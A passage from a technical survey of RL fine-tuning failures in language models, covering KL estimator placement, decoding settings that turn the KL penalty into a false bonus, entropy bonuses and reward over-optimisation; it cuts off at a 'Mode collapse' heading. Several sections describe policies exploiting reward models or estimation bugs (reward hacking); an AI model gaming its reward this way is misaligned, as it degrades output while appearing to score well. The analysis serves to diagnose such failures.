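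Zhu and colleagues explain the result at the level of single tokens. Lowering the probability of a sampled token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. A pretrained model already favours sensible alternatives, so much of the freed probability goes to them. Probability also moved to E for the same reason in the example where the policy started with most of its probability on gibberish. Their experiment is closer to the four-response case, in which the policy started from the reference model and converged on B.

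Two other features protected their runs. The policy generated its own samples, so once it stopped making a mistake, training stopped penalizing that mistake. Their loss also uses a token's probability instead of its logarithm, which scales the token's gradient by that probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as the token becomes less likely, even on a slightly outdated sample.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested GRPO with those protections weakened, reusing old samples for many updates and loosening the clipping. Before training collapsed, the policy assigned low-reward responses from the old samples far lower probability than the model that generated them had. The paper's method treats tokens in these responses with such large drops in probability as a warning sign and masks some of the updates that follow.

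Fresh samples may not be enough for long tasks. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines GRPO training of search agents, models that look up information over several steps. Negative weights outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, and when training collapsed, entropy rose and the probabilities of the sampled tokens fell. The paper suggests that the imbalance gradually flattened the policy. This is still a hypothesis, based on signals that moved together. It describes a policy that loses reward while becoming more random, which is closer to Lee and Lim's account than to the repetitive models that Arnal and colleagues observed.

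## How a mismeasured KL penalty rewards bad text

Training can also go wrong when the policy generates its own samples, because the KL penalty is only an estimate. Training code estimates the divergence from the log ratios of sampled tokens, which can be negative, unlike the true divergence.

Negative values do no harm if the tokens come from the policy itself. The ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) then averages at most 1, because multiplying it by π(y) and summing leaves only reference probabilities, so strongly negative log ratios must be rare. A log ratio of −4.5 means that the reference model gives the response 90 times the policy's probability, and at most one draw in 90 can have a log ratio that low. Positive values on the other draws offset the negative ones.

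Some decoding settings break this guarantee by changing the draw. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A forced minimum length bans the end token, which closes a response, until the response is long enough. In each case the software rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to sum to one before drawing, but the penalty usually still uses the original probabilities. The average log ratio of a sampled token is then

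KL(q‖q_ref) + ln(m_π/m_ref),

where q and q_ref are the rescaled distributions of the two models, and m_π and m_ref are the total probabilities that the models originally gave to the allowed tokens. The first term is never negative. The second is negative whenever the policy gives the allowed tokens less probability than the reference model does, and it can outweigh the first.

### Twenty forced tokens

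Suppose the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.1, but a minimum length bans it. A token that takes 0.3 of the remaining probability under both models has a probability of 0.003 under the policy and 0.27 under the reference model. Its log ratio is

ln 0.003 − ln 0.27 = −4.5.

If the models agree on how to divide the remaining probability, every allowed token has this same log ratio. The true divergence at this step is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.1) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.9), or about +2.2. With λ = 0.05, 20 forced tokens add 4.5 to the policy's return, which is more than any reward between 0 and 1. Raising the end token's probability to 0.9999 would double the bonus to 9.1, and the bonus has no upper limit.

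Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the TRL library's documentation, describes this failure and warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the reward. But it gets one detail backwards by attributing the negative estimate to a very low probability on the end token. That would make the log ratio here about +0.1, a small penalty.

How training would increase the bonus is less obvious, because the bonus's direct effect is to shrink itself. The optimiser treats it as a fixed weight on the sampled token, so a positive bonus makes that token more likely and the end token less likely. But a token's weight normally includes the bonuses on later tokens too. If the policy finishes its answer early, the end token becomes likely at all the remaining forced steps, which raises the bonuses there, so training can reinforce early finishes followed by filler. The end token is also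 never sampled during those steps, so a negative average weight raises its probability.

Reward can therefore fall without sample likelihood falling, because the bonus is largest for tokens with high probability under the reference model. Both fall only if the text itself gets worse, for instance through filler that has low probability under the reference model.

### Truncated sampling

Top-k sampling can hide a fall in both reward and likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while the policy gives them 0.1 and 0.06 and spreads the other 0.84 over the rest of the vocabulary. With k = 2, sampling from the policy still produces only those two tokens, in the same proportions as under the reference model. Each token has a log ratio of −1.6, although the true divergence is about +0.9. The training samples look fine, but sampling from the full vocabulary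 would produce one of the other tokens 84% of the time, and both reward and sample likelihood would probably drop. When the distribution is very flat, a small update can also change which tokens are in the top k.

The maximum bonus depends on the sampling method and the length of the response. With top-k sampling at k = 50 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the average log ratio cannot go below −6.9 per token. Top-p sampling is much safer because the allowed tokens together always have at least a fraction p of the policy's probability. At p = 0.9, the limit is −0.105 per token. With λ = 0.05, this can add about 0.1 to the return over 20 tokens, but up to 5.3 over 1,000 tokens.

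A sampling temperature below 1 can have a similar effect if the code ignores it when computing log-probabilities. If the policy's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the reference model's are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, sampling at temperature 0.4 gives an average log ratio of −0.023, while the true KL divergence is +0.020.

Reports of actual runs are scarce. In *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes training the small model Gemma 2B to answer questions. TRL reported a KL divergence of −5529.82 and warned that the generation settings might be wrong, and the run then failed with invalid probabilities. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The user had also tried setting a minimum length, one of the options the FAQ warns against. When the policy draws its own tokens, a log ratio that low has a probability of at most e^−5529, so chance cannot explain it.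 Nobody in the thread diagnosed the cause, which could have been a numerical error. The case shows that a strongly negative estimate is a warning sign, but not that the policy had learned to exploit the estimate.

### Three estimators of the same divergence

Developers often replace the plain log ratio with another estimator. The usual names come from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. Writing x for the log ratio, ln π − ln π_ref, the three common choices are

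k1 = x, k2 = x²/2, k3 = e^(−x) − 1 + x.

Averaged over the policy's own draws, k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence, and k2 is close to it when the two models are similar. k2 and k3 are never negative. Applied to the step with the end token, they give:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | 2.29 | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| Any other token | −4.50 | 10.12 | 84.50 |
| Average over the policy's own draws | 2.22 | 2.70 | 2.22 |
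| Average with the end token banned | −4.50 | 10.12 | 84.50 |

Switching to k3 keeps the KL estimate from going negative but doesn't make it accurate. With the end token banned, the switch turns a false bonus of 4.5 per token into a penalty of 84.5, while the true divergence is 2.2.

k3 became popular because it usually varies less than k1 between samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that this advantage can disappear when the models are far apart. In the table's example, the variance of k3 over the policy's own draws is about 68, against 0.46 for k1.

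### Right average, wrong gradient

Even with clean samples, an estimator with the right average can train the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the parameters changes both how often the policy writes each response and the value of the estimator k for that response. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[k · ∇ln π] + E_π[∇k].

Subtracting λk from the reward, as PPO systems usually do, gives only the first part, because the code treats k as a fixed number. Adding λk to the loss and differentiating, as GRPO does with k3, gives only the second. The missing part is sometimes zero and sometimes not. For whole responses sampled from the policy, the results are:

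| Estimator and placement | Divergence whose gradient the penalty follows | Effect on a joint fall |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | none beyond the exact objective |
| k2 in the loss | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | none beyond the exact objective |
| k1 in the loss | none, the average gradient is zero | removes the penalty; can cause a joint fall with altered or old samples |
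| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | changes the penalty |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | can cause a joint fall |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the results for the loss and reports finding such errors in open-source training code. Liu and colleagues present the match between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as newly proven, but Tang and Munos had published the same gradient four months earlier.

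### k1 in the loss

The gradient of k1 is ∇ln π, because the reference model does not depend on the policy's parameters. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. Tang and Munos tested this with a simulated policy choosing among 100 options, with four samples per update. The divergence rose when they tried to minimise it this way, probably because random updates made the policy drift.

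Liu and colleagues saw the same lack of effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems. Even with a coefficient of 0.5, the run with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

The noise can do more damage in other runs. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1.

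The error is more serious if the samples come from an older policy and the code omits the importance ratio. The loss then has the same effect as raising the baseline by λ, which can make reward and likelihood fall together. This may be why Shah and colleagues found that the instability got worse when they made several updates from each batch.

Altered decoding has the same effect. In the forced-length example, each forced token raises the end token's logit by almost λ, however probable the end token already is. Here the gradient directly increases the false bonus, so the optimiser does not need to find it through later tokens.

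### k3 in the loss

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇ln π. On average, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) rather than of the intended KL(π‖π_ref). Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation incidental. The log-ratio part of k3 contributes nothing to the average gradient, so the whole effect comes from the extra term π_ref/π − 1, which is included only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves the average KL estimate unchanged but multiplies the penalty's average gradient by the same constant, so a constant of zero removes the penalty's average effect.

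Swapping the models changes the target policy. In the three-response example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the intended objective at λ = 1 gives the best answer a probability of 0.731, and k3 in the loss gives it 0.707. At λ = 0.1 the gap is larger, with more than 0.999 under the intended objective and 0.952 under k3 in the loss. A developer who trained to the intended optimum and then switched to k3 in the loss would see reward and likelihood both fall slightly because the target had changed.

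Otherwise this error mostly changes the strength of the penalty. When the policy gives a response far more probability than the reference model, the correct downward weight keeps growing with the log ratio, but the weight from k3 levels off at λ. When the policy gives it far less, the upward weight can become very large. In the end-token example, a non-end token gets an upward weight of 89λ instead of 4.5λ. This pushes the policy toward text that is likely under the reference model, so it should not directly cause a joint fall, though one huge update could destabilise training. If training starts from the reference model, reward also cannot fall below its initial value while the swapped objective is improving, by the same argument as for J.

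In practice the difference seems to matter most when the models are far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 MATH problems and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, but k3 barely did.

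That experiment also exposed an error in many token-by-token losses. These losses count the divergence at each token but ignore how choosing that token affects the divergence at later tokens. Including this later effect reduced the divergence faster. Omitting it gives only part of the intended gradient, which weakens the penalty but does not reward bad text.

Comparisons in ordinary RL training favour the correct gradient, though they disagree about its effect on entropy. Shah and colleagues found that training was stable with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The policy trained with k1 in the reward also had lower entropy. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss, which should have the same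 gradient for whole responses. They used a different model and a stronger penalty, so the effect on entropy probably depends on the setup.

### k3 in the reward

Putting k3 in the reward is the most dangerous of these choices. The average update includes the intended penalty, but it also increases KL(π_ref‖π), which pushes the policy away from responses the reference model would write.

Consider a good response with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the good response a probability of 0.9, but the policy has drifted and gives it only 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the sample weights are:

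| Response | Weight with k1 | Weight with k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.29 | −0.41 |
| Bad | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Training with k1 restores the good response, but k3 gives that response the lower weight, so its probability falls further. Reward and sample likelihood both decline, even though the samples come from the policy and the estimator is correct on average. The downward pressure persists because k3 grows as fast as the response becomes rare.

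The policy recovers if it gives the good response a probability above about 6%, so a run that starts at the reference model is not at immediate risk of failing. At λ = 1, the threshold is about 19%. A stronger penalty therefore makes this failure easier to reach, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect. In a long text, the policy may well drop below the threshold for some tokens by chance.

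Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse in both Qwen and Llama when they included the k3 estimate of the KL penalty in the reward, at all four coefficients. The drop in accuracy shows that the reward fell, but they did not report sample likelihood. Their runs are good evidence that the error can ruin training, but only suggestive evidence that it makes reward and likelihood fall together.

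Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. In a test with Qwen at a coefficient of 0.1, this version did better than k3 in the loss alone and beat k1 in the reward on the science questions.

### Clipped log ratios

Some developers limit extreme log ratios instead of changing the estimator. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a penalty that clips each log ratio to the range [−τ, τ]. Clipping makes the estimate less noisy. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2λτ, so at λ = 0.05 lowering τ from 100 to 10 makes the bound 5.5 times smaller. Clipping also changes the policy's objective, and more samples do not remove that mismatch.

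Clipping mainly weakens the penalty. Once a response's log ratio passes τ, the penalty stops increasing as the response becomes less likely under the reference model, so sample likelihood can drop a long way if such text gets a higher reward.

A very tight threshold can be worse, because it can turn the penalty into a bonus for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes 0.5% of the time. The log ratio is then 3.0 for that response and about −0.1 for the remaining 90%, so the true divergence is 0.21. With τ = 0.5, clipping lowers the 3.0 to 0.5, and the average becomes −0.04. If τ is 1 or more, the average cannot be negative when the samples come from the policy itself.

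If the code clips the log ratio of the whole response, the bonus is small, at most about 0.11λ for τ = 0.5. If it clips each token separately, the bonus adds up across tokens and could reach 5.3 over 1,000 tokens at λ = 0.05. To reach that, the policy would put 39% of its probability at every step on tokens that have almost no probability under the reference model. This could make reward and likelihood fall together, but only with a clipping threshold so tight that developers should notice the problem in the unclipped values.

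### Fixing the measurement

To fix negative KL estimates, the FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no minimum length, top-k off and top-p set to 1. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same settings in its PPO example. A maximum length is harmless because it ends a response without changing how earlier tokens are sampled.

If a task needs a minimum length, the code can apply the ban to both models and rescale their probabilities before computing the log ratio. In the forced-length example, the token then has a probability of 0.3 under both models, so its log ratio is zero.

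A useful check is the average of π_ref/π over the sampled tokens, which should not exceed 1 when the policy draws them. In the example, it is 90 when the end token is banned. Small batches often give values well below 1 because the average depends on rare tokens, so only persistently high values are a clear warning. Lambert describes another source of error, which checking the settings alone may miss. The software that generates text and the software that trains on it can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

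Putting k1 in the reward is the simplest way to get a correct gradient. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select it in the training libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Putting k2 in the loss also works when it is computed over whole responses, but a token-by-token version leaves out the effects on later tokens.

With older samples, the penalty also needs an importance ratio. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's usual KL term has a biased gradient when samples are older. Liu and colleagues attribute such bias to a missing ratio and recommend correcting the KL term explicitly. For k3 in the loss, omitting the ratio should distort the penalty but not push a response's probability down indefinitely, because the weight turns positive once the response becomes rarer than under the reference model.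 This fits the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with samples up to 20 steps old. Training stayed stable with k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, but became unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty.

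## Entropy bonuses without a reference model

A direct way to test the entropy term is to keep it in the objective and delete the likelihood term. That leaves the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning:

E_π[r(y)] + α · H(π)

The entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Researchers in robotics and games have long used entropy bonuses because a policy that stays random keeps trying new actions.

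An entropy bonus acts as a KL penalty with the uniform distribution in place of the reference model, because H(π) = ln N − KL(π‖uniform) when there are N possible responses. If the bonus has weight α, the optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/α), so only the reward makes good text more likely than gibberish.

### A vocabulary of mostly poor tokens

At one step, for example, the policy might choose among 50,000 tokens, of which 50 are reasonable. The other 49,950 are poor choices with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ each, or 0.05% in total. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with 2 nats of entropy.

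Moving 1% of the policy's probability evenly onto the poor tokens leaves each of them very unlikely, at about 2 · 10⁻⁷, but there are so many that entropy rises by 0.142 nats. Sample likelihood falls by 0.164, because the poor tokens have a log-probability of −18.4 under the reference model. The KL divergence rises by the difference, 0.022. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the move, while a KL penalty discourages it even though it contains the same entropy term.

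The table shows how the policy changes further. The last two columns give the total average update to the poor tokens' logits, assuming one logit per token and a coefficient of 1.

| Probability moved | Gain in entropy | KL divergence | Update from entropy bonus | Update from KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.008 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.02 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.44 | +1.00 | −0.49 |
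| 50% | 5.10 | 3.11 | +2.21 | −1.90 |

The entropy bonus has little effect at first because poor tokens start with low probability, and the update to a token's logit is proportional to its probability. As these tokens gain probability, the bonus raises their logits faster and the drift speeds up. A KL penalty opposes this drift more strongly the further the policy moves from the reference model.

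Reward can offset the entropy bonus, but the result is sensitive to the bonus's coefficient, α. If a good token has a reward of 1 and a poor one 0, the optimal policy puts 4% of its probability on poor tokens at α = 0.1 and 87% at α = 0.2. With a KL penalty instead, the share on poor tokens never exceeds the reference model's 0.05%, whatever the penalty's coefficient.

The problem is worse for longer responses. If the policy moves 1% of its probability to poor tokens at every step, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one poor token. If a single poor token reduces a response's reward from 1 to 0, the expected loss is 0.63. At α = 0.05, the entropy bonus over 100 tokens is 0.71, so the move still increases the overall objective.

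Real vocabularies are even more lopsided. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. The paper also proves a lower bound on total tail instability, the sum of |1 + ln π| over all unlikely tokens. In the example, this sum starts at about 870,000, but the poor tokens' logits move by only 0.008 in total, so the sum indicates little about how fast trouble starts. Hu and colleagues themselves describe it as a diagnostic and note that the real update also depends on the network.

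### Maximum-entropy RLHF on Pythia models

The most direct test in RLHF comes from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. Their starting point was the success of SimPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with neither a reference model nor a separate reward model. They show that SimPO follows from the maximum-entropy objective in four steps:

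1. The optimal policy is π(y) = exp(r(y)/α)/Z, so r(y) = α · ln π(y) + α · ln Z.
2. Under the usual model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The ln Z terms cancel, leaving α · (ln π(y₁) − ln π(y₂)).
3. Replacing α with β/|y|, where β is a constant and |y| is the response's length, gives SimPO's length-normalised score.
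4. Subtracting a fixed target margin from the difference gives SimPO's loss.

The third step is slightly inexact because α is not constant when the two responses differ in length. Redoing the optimisation with β/|y| from the start adds a term, β/|y₁| − β/|y₂|, to the reward difference. For β = 2 and lengths of 50 and 100 tokens, this term is 0.02, so the link still holds approximately.

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the same objective works online, where the policy generates its own samples. They trained Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. One set of runs used a KL penalty, and the other used a length-normalised entropy bonus with β between 0.01 and 0.5. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

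The fine-tuned 1B model won 30–35% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, and well-behaved runs with a KL penalty reached 50–55%. With an entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits KL-penalised training, the 1B model over-optimised at every entropy coefficient, exploiting the reward model at the expense of quality. At a tenth of that learning rate it did reasonably well, but a run without the bonus also reached about 50%, so the bonus does not explain the improvement.

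The 2.8B model did worse. None of its entropy-bonus runs beat the fine-tuned model, even at a learning rate of 5 · 10⁻⁸, while KL-penalised training worked well at a rate twenty times higher for the same number of steps.

The KL curves fit the vocabulary example. In a well-tuned run with a penalty, divergence from the reference model grew at first and then almost levelled off, but with an entropy bonus it kept growing nearly linearly. The 1B and 2.8B models ended at almost the same divergence, yet only the larger one collapsed, so there seems to be no universal safe distance. Divergence between consecutive policies also kept increasing in the entropy-bonus runs, and tightening PPO's clipping range to 10⁻⁴ did not prevent this at 2.8B.

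The entropy bonus rose in over-optimised runs, while in strong runs it declined and settled. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes reward hacking worse, but they acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational and that they ran each setting with only one random seed. The causation could also run the other way, since a policy that is already breaking down may produce text that is more random and so receive a larger bonus.

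They tried to separate the two by reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded low entropy. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the bonus had failed, the 1B model trained stably with β at 0.05 or 0.1. At β = 0.01, however, the reversed term was too weak to restrain the policy. This suggests the 1B model would have over-optimised at this learning rate even without a bonus, though the bonus may well have made the over-optimisation worse. With the sign reversed, no coefficient they tried gave a stable improvement at 2.8B.

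None of these runs shows reward and likelihood falling together, because Çağatan and Akgün plot reward, the entropy bonus and KL divergence but not sample likelihood. Sample likelihood equals −KL(π‖π_ref) − H(π), so it must have dropped wherever divergence and entropy both rose. This assumes the summaries did not get much shorter, since the plotted bonus is an average per token. Whether reward also fell is less clear, because over-optimisation can damage the text while the learned reward keeps rising. If GPT-4o-mini's evaluation counts as the reward, then reward and likelihood probably both fell in the failed 2.8B runs.

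### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models usually worry about too little entropy. These models learn from problems with checkable answers, often without a KL penalty, and their policies tend to converge early in training on a few ways of solving each problem, which is called entropy collapse.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law relating performance to entropy, R = −a · e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Under this law, performance cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy. Their runs covered eleven models and used a KL coefficient of zero. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, and by then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

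The cause is a covariance similar to the one that governs reward and likelihood. Substituting −ln π(y) into the earlier rule for the natural gradient shows that entropy changes at the rate −Cov(ln π, w), where w is the sample weight. Entropy therefore falls when responses that are already probable get high weights, and rises when rare responses do. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive throughout training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

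An entropy bonus looks like the obvious cure, but the measured gains are small. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, both compared training without a bonus, with a plain bonus, and with a version of their own that concentrates on likelier tokens. The scores are average percentages on mathematics benchmarks, which differ between the two papers:

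| Comparison | Model | No bonus | Plain bonus | Modified bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |

The plain bonus's advantage in Jiang and colleagues' comparison comes entirely from AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, it scored lower than training without a bonus. The clearest benefit in Shen's results was speed, as the smaller Qwen model reached ordinary GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57. Shen also cites an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which changing the size of the bonus left accuracy unchanged.

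### Runaway entropy

Larger bonuses can badly degrade the model. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. By then, the model's first token was almost uniformly distributed over the vocabulary, and its solutions were strings of mostly meaningless tokens. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. In a run by Hu and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.05 drove entropy to its maximum.

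The safe range also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes two runs of a 3B model with the same coefficient. Entropy fell in the run on mathematics alone and exploded when the training data also included code. A different balance between reward and bonus in the two runs could explain this. In the vocabulary example, halving the reward for a good token has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling α. Starting from α = 0.1, either change would raise the poor tokens' share from 4% to 87%.

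In one of Shen's runs with a constant coefficient, entropy was stable early on but fluctuated wildly after step 200, while the scores stopped improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from post-training, concludes that a global bonus "has no stable setting", because its strength is fixed while the pressure toward collapse varies. That slightly overstates the problem, since the runs with small coefficients stayed stable, though they gained little.

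Shen offers a theoretical reason why bonuses work better in games. The bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one includes a bias term, which for responses of T tokens is

α · (T · ln V − ln M),

where V is the vocabulary size and M is the number of optimal responses. If 50 of 50,000 tokens are good at every step, this comes to about 6.9 · α · T. At α = 0.002 and 1,000 tokens it is 13.8, so for a task that pays at most 1 the bound guarantees nothing. That does not prove the policy will be bad. But Shen also simulated a choice among 100,000 actions, and there a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and gave no gain when fewer than 5 were.

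Several groups have tried to keep the benefit without the explosion:

- Shen leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy calculation and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a set range. In a separate comparison, the adjustment prevented a blow-up and kept responses shorter, but scores were similar with a constant coefficient.
- Jiang and colleagues count only the likeliest tokens, and only at the positions with the highest entropy. They also penalise departures from the initial entropy in either direction, so maximum randomness no longer pays.
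- Skywork-OR1 uses an adaptive loss that, according to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), sets a floor under entropy. In Hu and colleagues' tests it beat GRPO on two Qwen-based models but lost on Qwen2.5-7B, by 40.4 to 41.2.
- *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces the fixed coefficient with an adaptive controller.

Other papers avoid the bonus. *Magistral* instead raises the upper clipping limit on the importance ratio, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. Cui and colleagues limit the updates applied to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, reports that the better of their two methods raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B.

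Runaway entropy is probably the clearest way for an entropy term to make reward and likelihood fall together. A model that writes random tokens cannot solve the problems, so its reward drops. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's next-token distribution is as concentrated as Hu and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B's to be, the original model would have given nearly every token in the runaway output a probability below one in a million, so the samples' log-likelihood would be below about −13.8 per token.

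### The same term inside a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün's experiments count against Lee and Lim's entropy explanation, because the runs with a KL penalty also included an entropy term, which was stronger than the largest entropy bonus tested. The KL coefficient was 0.05, applied to whole responses. The largest entropy bonus had β = 0.5 divided by the length of the summary, or about 0.009 at the maximum of 53 tokens. A well-tuned run with the stronger entropy term stayed stable because it also included the likelihood term.

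The likelihood term does not always prevent over-optimisation. One KL-penalised run over-optimised too, and it differed from a successful run only in its coefficient. *Magistral* dropped the penalty altogether after finding that it mainly hindered training. But neither case suggests that the entropy half of the penalty caused the problem.

The entropy term could become harmful inside a penalty if its weight differed from the likelihood term's. In the vocabulary example, moving 1% of the probability lowers the likelihood term by 0.164 and raises the entropy term by 0.142, so the move increases their weighted sum once the likelihood term loses more than about 13% of its weight. Code that averages ln π_ref over the tokens of a response but sums ln π would reduce that weight much further. For a 30-token text, it would divide the likelihood term by 30 and leave something close to a pure entropy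 bonus. Lee and Lim's runs may have had this mismatch, since their scaling is unclear, but it would not be a complete explanation, because −ln π encourages imitation when the samples come from the reference model.

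## How a joint fall differs from similar failures

Several better-known failures of preference training share symptoms with a joint fall. The table shows how five quantities move in each. The last column is the policy's probability for a fixed good answer, which is not the same as sample likelihood.

| Failure | Learned reward | True quality | Sample likelihood | Entropy | Response probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
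| Joint fall | falls | usually falls | falls | rises or falls | varies |
| Reward over-optimisation | rises | rises, then falls | usually falls | varies | varies |
| Mode collapse | usually rises | varies | may rise | falls | rises for a few answers, falls for the rest |
| Reversed reward sign | falls | falls | changes little | changes little | falls |
| Likelihood displacement in DPO | no reward model; the preference margin rises | varies | seldom reported | varies | falls |
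| Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO | rises, may later collapse | follows the reward | not reported | rises in search agents | stalls or falls |

Entropy alone is not enough to identify a joint fall. Entropy must rise if the exact objective causes the fall, but negative weights on old samples can also cause one by driving the policy toward a single bad response, which lowers entropy.

### Reward over-optimisation

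In reward over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has started to drop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and they optimised policies against proxy reward models trained on its labels. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

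R = d · (a − c · ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

and a and c are fitted constants. The derivative is zero at ln d = a/c − 1, where the gain peaks. The gain is back to zero at ln d = a/c, where d is e times larger, so the policy has lost all its improvement once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score keeps growing, roughly in proportion to d.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

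Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the possible gain is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the divergence the policy may use, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Divergence beyond the logarithm brings no further guaranteed gain. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3. Ten times as much data raises it to 15.6 and the bound by only 8%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variance.

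As the divergence grows, sample likelihood also falls, unless entropy falls by more than the divergence grows. Such a run differs from a joint fall because the learned reward is still rising. If gold reward were used instead, the late stage of the run would count as a joint fall.

A KL penalty normally limits the damage, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that it can fail when errors in the reward model are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely high scores are not very rare. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of the reference model's responses score above t. If 1% of a policy's responses score above 1,000, it gains about 10 reward points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.082. If instead 0.01% score above 100,000, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0013. No ordinary KL coefficient would prevent this. The other 99.99% of responses are unchanged, so true quality stays near the reference model's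 and the divergence looks normal.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality indefinitely. The two reward models tested in the paper seemed light-tailed. An adversarial search found a high-scoring text, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward, such as a checker's 0 or 1, cannot be heavy-tailed.

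### Mode collapse

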